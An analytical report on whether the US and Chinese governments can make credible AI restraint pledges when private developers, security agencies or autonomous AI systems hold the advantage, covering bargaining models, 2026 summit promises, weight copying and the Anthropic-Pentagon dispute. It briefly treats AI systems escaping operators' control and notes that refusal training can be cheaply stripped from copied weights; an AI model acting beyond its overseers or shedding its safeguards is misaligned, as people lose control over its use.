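# Whether a government can bind the firms and AI systems that would hold its advantage

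## What a government promises, and who would have to keep the promise

A pledge of restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) is a government's promise to rival states that it will limit how it develops or uses advanced AI. States have long made such promises about weapons they owned, but a government that pledges restraint in AI may neither own nor operate the systems it promises to limit. In the United States, private companies build the leading systems, security agencies adopt some of them, and the systems can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. A *holder* of the AI advantage is any actor with practical command of it, whether a developer, a security agency or an AI system acting on its own.

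A rival that hears such a pledge therefore has to judge both whether the president who gives it is sincere and whether people (and perhaps machines) who never promised anything will act as though they had. A pledge is *credible* when the rival believes it strongly enough to change its own behavior, for instance by calling off an attack. Theorists of war have long studied how hard it is to make promises credible, and the problem is already a practical one for AI. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in the autumn of 2026 the two governments made each other further promises about AI.

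### The promises of autumn 2026

Xi Jinping, China's president, paid a state visit to Washington in late September 2026, and each government then published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two passages on AI side by side. The American passage, from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel through which the two governments can contact each other about SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The passage from China's State Council is almost identical but uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI", even though the White House had also announced that the two sides agreed to use the new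 name, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

These texts require the two governments to talk to each other and keep a communication line working, but not to refrain from building or using anything. Even the duty to use the line is vague. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Trump said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added some detail to the agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. ChinaTechNews.com's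 *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

Neither government's AI passage mentions companies, but even these modest undertakings depend on them. If something goes badly wrong inside a private American laboratory, the US government can report it through the channel only if somebody at the laboratory tells officials or they find out for themselves.

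The November promise is bolder, but it is harder to establish what was agreed. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI; the fullest account is AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is weaker. It reports only that Xi urged both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which is not confined to the military, and it does not say that Trump agreed. The same account does list an agreement on an action plan for the relationship as a whole, so if it omits one on military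 AI, that is probably because the presidents' exchange was informal or because Beijing preferred not to have it in writing. The promise again does not mention companies.

Bessent's wording also shifts. In one sentence the rule covers "any military decisions"; a little later it covers the launch of a "major military operation". If a general ordered an offensive and an AI system then picked the targets with nobody checking, that would break the broad rule but satisfy the narrow one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

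### Why a good bargain can fail

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states ever fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful division of what is in dispute should nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon gave two main answers. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it, so each may misjudge what the other will accept. Or they face a *commitment problem*, in which both prefer a particular deal to war, but one will later be strong enough to break the deal and cannot prove in advance that it will keep it.

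The September measures, a hotline and an exchange of testing methods, are aimed at the first problem and can correct mistaken beliefs. They do very little about the second, which would remain even if each side knew everything about the other's machines.

Robert Powell took up the second answer in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), and traced several apparently different routes to war back to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 200, of which 20 comes now and 180 later. A leads in AI. B would win a war now with probability 0.5, but with probability only 0.1 once A's lead has matured. War costs each side 30 whenever it is fought.

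If B attacks now, it expects half of 200, minus the 30 it loses by fighting, which is 70. A expects the same, and the war destroys the other 60. If B waits, a later war over the remaining 180 would win it 18 on average but lose it 30, so B would do better to give in. A knows this and can keep the whole 180. Without a promise it believes, the most B can get from peace is therefore the 20 being divided today. Since 70 is more than 20, B attacks. This is a *preventive attack*, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later, and B need not be aggressive or confused to launch it.

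Suppose A promises that B will get 10 now and 90 later, and that A will take the same. Each side would end with 100, more than the 70 that war brings.

| What happens | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks now | 70 | 70 |
| A makes the pledge and keeps it | 100 | 100 |
| A makes the pledge and breaks it later | 190 | 10 |

In the last row, A can keep the 90 when the time comes to hand it over, and B's threat to fight will be empty. So B has to estimate the probability q that the later part of the pledge will be kept. Accepting the pledge is worth 10 + 90q to B, which is at least 70 only if q is at least two thirds. Below that B attacks, even though A may have been honest.

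A could reduce the trust B needs by promising more, but only up to a point. An A that means to keep its word still prefers peace as long as it retains 70, so it could offer B all of the 20 now and as much as 110 later. B would accept that offer if 20 + 110q were at least 70, which requires a q of about 0.45 or higher. If B trusts A less than that, B would reject every offer that an honest A prefers to war.

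The arithmetic also shows why Powell emphasizes *large* shifts. Suppose B's chance of winning were to slip only from 0.5 to 0.45. A later war would then be worth 51 to B, so A would have to leave B at least that much to avoid one, whether or not it had promised to. With the 20 it gets now, B would receive 71 from peace, slightly more than from fighting now. If B's later chance falls below about 0.44, the threat of a later war no longer secures enough to make peace worthwhile, and B has to rely on A's promise for the difference.

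### Whether AI would shift power that far

All of this depends on the fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and it is fair to doubt that AI would cause it. The strongest fear is of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Among nuclear powers, this would seem to require a way to disarm the rival or stop its missiles. Fearon is sceptical, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection on the race to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. A first strike that reliably destroyed a well-prepared nuclear arsenal would be enormously complex, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its computers off from outside networks and deliver warheads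 by other means. A perfect missile defence faces similar obstacles. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, and worries more that AI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups.

If Fearon is right, the commitment problem between Washington and Beijing is much smaller. If B's later chance of winning stays at 0.5 in the example, a later war is worth 60 to B. Peace is then worth up to 80 to B even without a promise, so B has no reason to attack.

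But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that what leaders do depends on what they believe about the technology. A leader who fears that a rival is about to acquire the means for a disarming strike may attack even if such a strike is technically unrealistic. Miles Brundage gives a similar warning there. The example suggests that a little fear is enough. Suppose B assigns probability r to the bad case, in which its later chance falls to 0.1. Peace without a promise is then worth at most 20 + 60(1 − r), which is below 70 when r exceeds one sixth, so B can prefer to fight even if it thinks Fearon is very probably right.

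These numbers understate how bad a war could be. B's losses in a nuclear exchange would far exceed 30, and if B expected one, it would be very unlikely to attack over a one-in-six suspicion. But a preventive attack on an AI programme could fall short of open war. Kreps and colleagues include cyberattack, sabotage and assassination as possibilities, and an attacker who can stay hidden may expect to lose very little. Fearon's doubt is therefore a good reason to think full-scale preventive war unlikely, but a weaker reason to expect B not to attack A's data centres.

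Mueller sorts the ways of averting such attacks into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial means hardening or hiding the facilities, which lowers B's chance of success if it attacks now. If that chance were 0.25 instead of 0.5, fighting would bring B only 20, no more than peace would. Punishment increases B's losses from attacking, provided the victim can tell who did it. Reassurance, which includes pledges of restraint, raises what B expects from leaving A alone. A pledge is easier to announce than the other two measures, but its value depends entirely on q.

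### How a pledge fails

A single probability combines three different worries. B may suspect that A's government never meant the pledge. It may trust the present government but not its successor, which is a serious concern when the important part of the bargain is due years from now and the record of it is a television interview. Or it may think that A's government is sincere and will remain so, but cannot make the holders comply.

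In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam called the last case *involuntary defection*, in which a government breaks an agreement because it cannot secure the necessary consent or compliance at home. He was thinking mainly of legislatures that refuse to ratify what their negotiators have signed. A company would play the same role if it kept training a forbidden model after its government had promised that nobody would.

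The pledge survives only if none of these things happens, so we multiply the probabilities, treating them as independent for simplicity. Suppose B assigns a probability of 0.9 each to A's government being sincere, its successors holding to the course, and the holders complying. Then q is about 0.73, and B accepts the original pledge. If each figure is 0.85 instead, q is about 0.61 and B attacks, though no single doubt is very grave. Even if B is certain of the government's sincerity and constancy, it will accept the pledge only if it thinks the holders are at least two-thirds likely to comply.

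The remedies also differ. A leader can show sincerity by giving up something valuable, and a ratified treaty makes it harder for a successor to change course, but neither helps much if the government lacks the power to stop a laboratory. Inability is also a convenient excuse, because when a company crosses the line, B may find it hard to tell whether the government was unable to stop it or chose to ignore it.

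### The holders

Developers are the most obvious holders of the advantage today, and American officials describe them that way. AsiaOne reported that Bessent, in the interview where he described the Shenzhen agreement, argued that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the country would be safest if American laboratories stayed ahead. On this account, private firms hold the lead that worries Beijing, but the presidents' understanding included nothing for those firms to sign.

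A security agency, which here means the armed forces as well as intelligence services, becomes a holder when it commands a system itself and can use it without asking the developer. The Shenzhen understanding is a current example of a promise that depends on such agencies. To keep it, officers and the designers of command systems will have to make sure, mostly in secret, that a human takes part in every major military decision. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A line between the two militaries is useful in a crisis, but it gives neither president any new control over how their own forces use AI.

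The remaining kind of holder is an AI system that acts on its own, meaning that its operators no longer effectively decide what it does with the advantage. The autumn statements show that governments take the possibility of losing control seriously, though not that any system has seized such an advantage. Bessent said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and Xi wanted it always under human control. A system acting on its own would be an odd party to a bargain, because its government could not fine or dismiss it and would have to rely on how its makers had trained it and on whatever means of shutting it down still worked.

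The holders can also change quickly. A trained AI model consists of its *model weights*, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. If a developer gives its weights to an agency, or a thief steals them, there is a new holder that no government decided to add.

One response is to bring the companies into the agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would set and enforce standards for telling military AI apart from civilian AI. They think companies would have commercial reasons to join because governments might pay more for compliant products, firms outside the cartel could lose access to lucrative markets, and states could help with the cost of complying. These incentives may or may not be enough, but the proposal takes into account that firms have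 to do much of what the states would be promising, which the autumn texts leave out.

### Not building and not using

How much any one holder matters depends on what the government has promised. *Development restraint* is a promise not to build or train certain systems, or not to develop them beyond an agreed point. *Use restraint* is a promise not to coerce or destroy another state with systems the government already has.

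In the example, development restraint, if it holds, keeps B's chances from falling to 0.1. B can still defend its share, so A's later goodwill hardly matters. Under use restraint, B's chances do fall, and B then has to trust A. A's promise to hand over 90 later is a promise of use restraint. Development restraint is clearly better for B, leaving aside whether B could check that A was complying.

A single holder can more easily break a promise not to develop a model than a promise not to use one to coerce another state. If five companies are able to train a forbidden model and four abstain, the fifth can still break their government's pledge. Coercion often requires more parties to cooperate. The government may need a developer to supply the model and keep it running, an agency to adapt it to the task, and officers to give the orders. A refusal by any of them could stop the operation, unless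 someone can bypass whoever refuses. A government that cannot guarantee restraint in development might therefore still make a believable promise about use, depending on how many holders there are and which of them need one another.

The September agreement contains neither sort of restraint. The Shenzhen understanding comes closer to a restraint on use, but it governs who decides without limiting what they may decide. A president could personally order an AI-assisted campaign to disable the other side's nuclear forces and still keep the promise as Bessent described it, because a human would have been involved.

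## When more holders weaken a promise, and when they strengthen it

Governments were making promises that depended on other people long before AI. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a *two-level game*, in which a leader negotiates both with foreign counterparts and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home, and needs an agreement that both sides will accept. Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision that an agreement needs to take effect, whether or not anybody votes. If a debtor government negotiates an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the trade unions then withhold their cooperation, ratification has failed. The country need not be a democracy. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty.

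Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win consent at home the *win-set*. A small win-set makes involuntary defection more likely, but it also helps in bargaining, since a negotiator can plead that people at home would never accept more. A government therefore has a motive to play down its control over its firms while bargaining, and to play it up once it wants the rival to believe it will keep the agreement. American officials did both before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where Jimmy Carter promised to free domestic oil prices. They worked to convince the other governments that Congress and public opinion limited what the president could do on energy, but that he could deliver the little he was prepared to promise. Germany and Japan enacted their side of the bargain more than six months before Carter acted, and he eventually kept his promise.

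Other leaders could not deliver what they had promised. American negotiators agreed in the Kennedy Round of trade talks to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, made Richard Nixon a promise about textiles that he could not keep. States usually have a reason not to cheat when they expect to deal with each other again, but that doesn't help a government that wants to comply and can't. According to Putnam, a demonstrated ability to deliver at home helps in that case.

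Private developers may also make it harder for a rival to interpret what it sees. In her own chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that commercial developers lead much of the most advanced work, on timelines and incentives that their governments may not share. She thinks this could weaken the signals that states send each other and lead to an escalation that no government chose. She gives no case of this happening, but one is easy to imagine. If Washington shelves a military AI programme as a sign of restraint and an American firm releases a much stronger model the same week, Beijing cannot easily tell which of the two reflects American policy.

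### When any one holder can break the promise

Suppose a government promises that nobody will train a certain model, and n developers could each train it. The rival, B, thinks each developer will abstain with probability p, whatever the others do. The promise holds only if all of them abstain, so its probability is pⁿ. This is 0.77 for five developers at p = 0.95, 0.60 for ten at 0.95, and 0.59 for five at 0.90. B needed a probability of at least two thirds to prefer the original pledge to an attack, so it would accept the pledge in the first case and reject it in the other two. At p = 0.95, B would accept the pledge with up to seven developers and reject it with eight or more.

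Those figures also apply only if B has no doubts about the government itself. If B sees a 0.9 probability that the government is sincere and a 0.9 probability that its successors will keep the promise, 0.77 falls to 0.63, and five fairly reliable firms are no longer reliable enough.

Even a responsible firm can break a pledge, so choosing responsible firms may not raise the chance that each keeps its promise far above 0.95. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine agents who care only about the common good. Each estimates the value of an act, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If e is the chance that any one of them mistakes a harmful act for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ. This is the earlier calculation, expressed as the chance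 of failure. If the act's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one of four agents goes ahead is about one half.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret, when the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism in the late 1970s and published it. The staff thought that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. A developer that sincerely believes its next model will make the world safer is in much the same position. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents who know about the problem should act alone only if they expect the benefits to exceed the harms by a wide margin, and that the margin should grow with the number of others who are holding back. That is good advice, though firms competing for customers have little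 incentive to follow it.

A more serious doubt about the arithmetic is whether the firms' decisions are independent. In the example of five developers who each keep the pledge with probability 0.95, the worst case for B is that no two breaches ever coincide. The five 0.05 chances of a breach then add up to 0.25, and the pledge holds with probability 0.75. In the best case, all five break the pledge together or none does, so it holds with probability 0.95. If B knows nothing about how the firms' decisions are related, it can conclude only that the probability lies between 0.75 and 0.95. The figure for independent firms, 0.77, is close to the bottom of that range.

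Firms would probably break the rule together, because they face the same courts and enforcement officials and many of the same commercial pressures. If four fifths of each firm's risk came from a general collapse of enforcement, in which every firm would break the rule at once, the probability that the pledge holds would be about 0.91.

Firms also watch one another. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, noted in 2025 that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. The first breach already breaks the pledge, so firms that follow add to the damage but don't make a broken pledge more likely. If B's figure of 0.95 allows for breaches by firms that would only follow others, then first breaches are rarer than the figure suggests, and the pledge's chance of holding is above 0.77. If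 B arrived at 0.95 by considering each firm alone, the chance is still 0.77, but a breach will spread.

Competition can also make breaches less likely to coincide. When four firms abstain, the fifth has more to gain by going ahead, because it would have the market for the forbidden model to itself. This lowers the figure, although it cannot fall below 0.75 as long as B is right about each firm.

B should probably care about a breach by a single firm if that firm is one of the leaders. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place in October 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and a Google model was close behind. No company had a large enough lead for B to watch it alone. A small firm that formally breaks the promise may produce nothing that frightens anyone. Even a leader's forbidden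 model does not lower B's chances in a war until somebody turns it into military or economic power. If only half of all breaches would have that result, five firms at 0.90 are as good for B as five at 0.95, and 0.59 rises back to 0.77.

### When the harmful act needs more than one holder

Coercing another state usually takes more than one party. Suppose that A's government cannot do it without a particular firm, which runs the necessary model on its own computers, and that B thinks each of the two would refuse with probability 0.8. The pledge then fails only if both go along, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so it holds with probability 0.96. B can be nearly sure that the pledge will hold without having great confidence in either party.

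This reverses the usual two-level game, because here the *breach* needs ratification at home. A president who never meant the pledge still needs the firm's cooperation to break it, and so does a successor who repudiates it. The firm's power to refuse therefore protects B against voluntary defection, whereas tighter government control of industry would not. B also does not have to multiply together its probability estimates for sincerity, succession and compliance, as it must when any one failure would break the promise.

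Correlation mostly helped development restraint, but it weakens use restraint. If the government and the firm would always make the same choice, the second refusal adds nothing and the probability is 0.80. If they would never both go along, it is 1. A president is most likely to want such an operation in a grave crisis, which is also when a firm's managers would find it hardest to refuse, so B should lean towards the lower end.

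B should also ask whether the government could find another supplier. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, mentions that the Pentagon made awards to four developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI). If any one of four firms could supply what the government needed, and each would refuse independently with probability 0.8, all four would refuse only 41% of the time. The pledge would then hold with probability 0.88. Having several firms therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits even for use restraint, because B is reassured by a firm the government cannot replace.

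A firm can also lose its veto by handing over the model weights. Patell and Guest observe that anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. An agency with its own copy and its own computers would need nothing more from the developer, and B would return to 0.80. Legal compulsion could also remove the veto, though how far Washington or Beijing can compel its companies is a separate question.

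Adding another party that can refuse would strengthen the pledge, at least in theory. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress a larger role in any decision to strike first. If Congress would also refuse with probability 0.8, the pledge would hold with probability 0.992. But a veto does not help if its holder hears of the plan too late or has no authority over it. Patell and Guest point out that a 2014 war-powers bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A quick attack with AI-derived weapons might meet neither condition.

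Vetoes also have a drawback for A. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse applies equally in reverse: if any one agent can spoil a project, the group will abandon too many good ones. A firm that can refuse to help coerce B may also refuse to help defend an ally, and a government might reasonably decide that reassuring B isn't worth that risk.

### One state holder in place of several

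Now suppose A's government takes over its developers, so that a single state holder controls both what the country builds and how the country uses it. Suppose also that B trusts this holder with probability 0.8 on each matter. The comparison below is this report's own illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions.

| Promise | Private firms hold the advantage | One state holder |
|---|---|---|
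| Not to develop (any of five firms, at 0.90 each, can break it) | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Not to use (the government and one firm, at 0.80 each, must both take part) | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The takeover makes A's promise not to develop more believable and its promise not to use less believable. Whether A gains depends on which promise it needs and how much confidence B requires. With the threshold of two thirds, only the development promise under private ownership fails, so the takeover makes that promise credible enough for B and still leaves the use promise above the threshold. If B required 0.9, because it had less to lose by attacking or feared the later shift in power more, only the use promise under private ownership would pass, and a takeover would bring it below the threshold.

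The gain for development restraint is the more fragile of the two results. If B trusted each firm at 0.96 instead of 0.90, the five firms together would do slightly better than the state. They could also do better at 0.90 if they mostly failed together, since B's combined trust in the five could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90.

Whatever the particular numbers, removing somebody who might have refused cannot make the harmful act less likely, so a takeover cannot strengthen a promise of use restraint unless it also changes how the government itself behaves. It might, but people who argue about state control disagree on whether the government would behave better or worse. The loss of confidence can be small. If the government could already choose among four suppliers, B's confidence would fall only from 0.88 to 0.80, and if it already had the weights, B's confidence would not fall at all.

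### Whether private firms really change the problem

Patell and Guest direct nearly all of their proposals at the United States government, and they consider the objection that companies seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI. They answer that this mismatch matters less than it seems. The government can buy strategic capabilities from firms that remain independent, as its awards to the four developers suggest, and it may become much more closely entwined with those firms. Even if it does not, rivals may believe it has. They cite AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players, which Chinese military researchers repeatedly connected with American state power.

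This is a good answer for restraint on use, which is the kind they have in mind. The act they fear is "trampling", an attack on another country's survival, and they expect the armed forces or some other part of government to carry it out. They set aside proposals to refrain from building the dangerous systems at all. It makes sense to begin with the government if it is the one that would trample.

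Even so, the answer treats firms mainly as suppliers and leaves out that a supplier might refuse. The more a government buys instead of building, the more it depends on the seller's continued consent. The answer also doesn't apply to development restraint, where a firm can train a forbidden model without any official's help.

Their point about mistaken beliefs matters for both development pledges and use pledges. If Beijing regards an American developer as an arm of the state, it will treat the developer's breach of a development pledge as Washington's choice, and it won't believe Washington's protest that it could not stop the company. Beijing will also largely discount the developer's power to refuse to help break a use pledge. The true probability that a use pledge holds might be 0.96, but a rival that thinks the firm's independence is a sham will act as if it were 0.80. The false belief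 that A controls its companies could therefore deprive A of the benefit of a private veto without giving it the benefit of actual control.

### Copies of the weights

All of these calculations assume a fixed list of holders, but model weights are easy to copy. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the leading open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips. A rival that knows a dangerous model exists may be unable to confirm that every copy is gone, even if the owner has deleted them all. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

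No pledge binds the people who obtain published or stolen weights. If a thousand people had copies and each had a 99.9% chance of behaving, the chance that all of them would behave would be only 37%. Barnett allows that the authorities might stop the spread if only a small group had the weights, but they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

People who own a copy of a model cannot break every promise. Training a successor beyond an agreed limit would still take a great many chips, so most of them could not do it. But they can use the model they already have. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on a controlled test by researchers at Epoch AI, the group behind the capabilities index. The researchers tested GLM 5.3, a Chinese *open-weight* model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, and it built working attacks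 on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If a private group used such a model in an attack, A's government would not have broken its promise, but B might have trouble telling that attack from one by A's government.

Published and stolen weights affect the balance between the two states differently. B can download any published model, so A's lead consists only of what A has beyond it. That margin is fairly narrow. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months, and adds that Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Barry, in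 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real lead could be longer. A thief who copied one of those private models would gain that entire lead.

This gap also limits how much a firm's refusal should reassure B. A government can run a published model on its own computers without the developer's consent. If every leading American firm refused, Washington could use Ergo and lose about six months of progress, or about three if it was willing to rely on Kimi. If a model that far behind would still be good enough for the operation B fears, B's confidence in a use pledge should be much closer to 0.80 than to 0.96, however sincere the firms' refusal would be.

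## Whether Washington and Beijing can direct their AI companies

A government needs the power to stop its AI companies if it promises development restraint, but its promise of use restraint is easier to believe if it cannot force them to help. In 2026 the United States government tried several of its powers on one developer, Anthropic, which made the limits of those powers clearer. China's government has broader powers, but much less is public about how it uses them on AI developers.

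### Stopping a release

Export control was the fastest of the American powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

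American export rules cover technology as well as goods, and they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department normally has to publish a new rule and invite comments, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, so writers at Lawfare and Just Security, two websites on national security law, had to guess at its legal basis. They thought Commerce had most likely relied on its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

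The power probably does not extend this far. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that the letter targeted the models themselves rather than any particular output that the rules control, and that outputs which do not exist yet cannot count as released. But a company would struggle to argue this in court, since the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary grounds on which judges review agencies. The company would have to show that Commerce had exceeded the statute or breached the Constitution. In this case, Commerce itself first dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, in a letter that Tech Policy Press quoted. On 30 June, after a review, it lifted the restrictions on both models, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

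The exemption for employees suggests that the order had applied to the company's own staff. A laboratory cannot easily improve a model that many of its researchers are not allowed to access, so an export order could slow development as well as release. Such an order would not forbid training, though, and the company could continue with American staff.

A US executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government 30 days of early access to a model for classified testing before release. The order rejects any system of licences or advance approval, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in The Cairo Review. Developers can legally decline, but several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access, and a firm that needs the government's goodwill may well agree. Congress could make early access mandatory. Until then, it rests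 on an order that any later president can revoke, as Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers to report safety tests and large computing clusters.

Secrecy law gives Washington limited control over AI companies. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret for a year at a time, with criminal penalties for disclosure and a right to claim compensation. But a developer need not seek a patent on a training method, and keeping the method secret would not stop anyone from training with it. Officials also cannot classify a purely private model under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, because it covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. Congress could restrict private AI information by statute, as it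 did for nuclear weapon design in the Atomic Energy Act, which applies no matter who produces the information.

### Making a firm supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest thing the president has to a power to command industry. The government can require a firm to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before any others. Commerce Department rules usually give the firm two or three weeks to accept or reject such an order, and wilful disobedience is a crime. But the rules also let a firm reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item. A developer that sells models only to users who accept certain limits could argue that both exceptions apply to an order for unrestricted use. The government would presumably reply that a usage policy cannot exempt a firm from the Act.

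Forcing a developer to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain requests would also raise a free speech problem. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier 2026) argues that regulating the documents in which developers set out a model's values faces First Amendment obstacles. A government that has the model's weights may not need to overcome that objection, since it can remove the refusals itself.

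The Act might also be used to stop a firm from carrying out a forbidden training run. It lets the president allocate materials and facilities, which could in principle include directing chips elsewhere, but that would be a novel use and the company would surely sue. The Act's main powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so Congress can end them without passing a law.

The most drastic option is to seize the company. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within two months, the Supreme Court overturned the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* because Congress had not authorized it. If Congress did authorize it, the government could take an AI laboratory by paying just compensation, which for a leading developer would probably be hundreds of billions of dollars. The government would get the weights and the computers,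 but the researchers could resign. Seizure therefore works better for using an existing model than for keeping a laboratory at the frontier.

The US government usually relies on contracts. It can set the terms and refuse to buy from a firm that objects, but a contract cannot bind a firm that will not sign. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use", and one supplier refused to accept it.

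### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The fullest account of the dispute that followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction from its usage policy for the Pentagon. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions that had always been there, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. By January 2026 the policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

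Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and would never let them hold a veto over it. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive military systems, unless it agreed to all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential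 to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) noted that this was the first such designation of an American company. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

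Hegseth had invoked two different statutes, which sent the dispute to two different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

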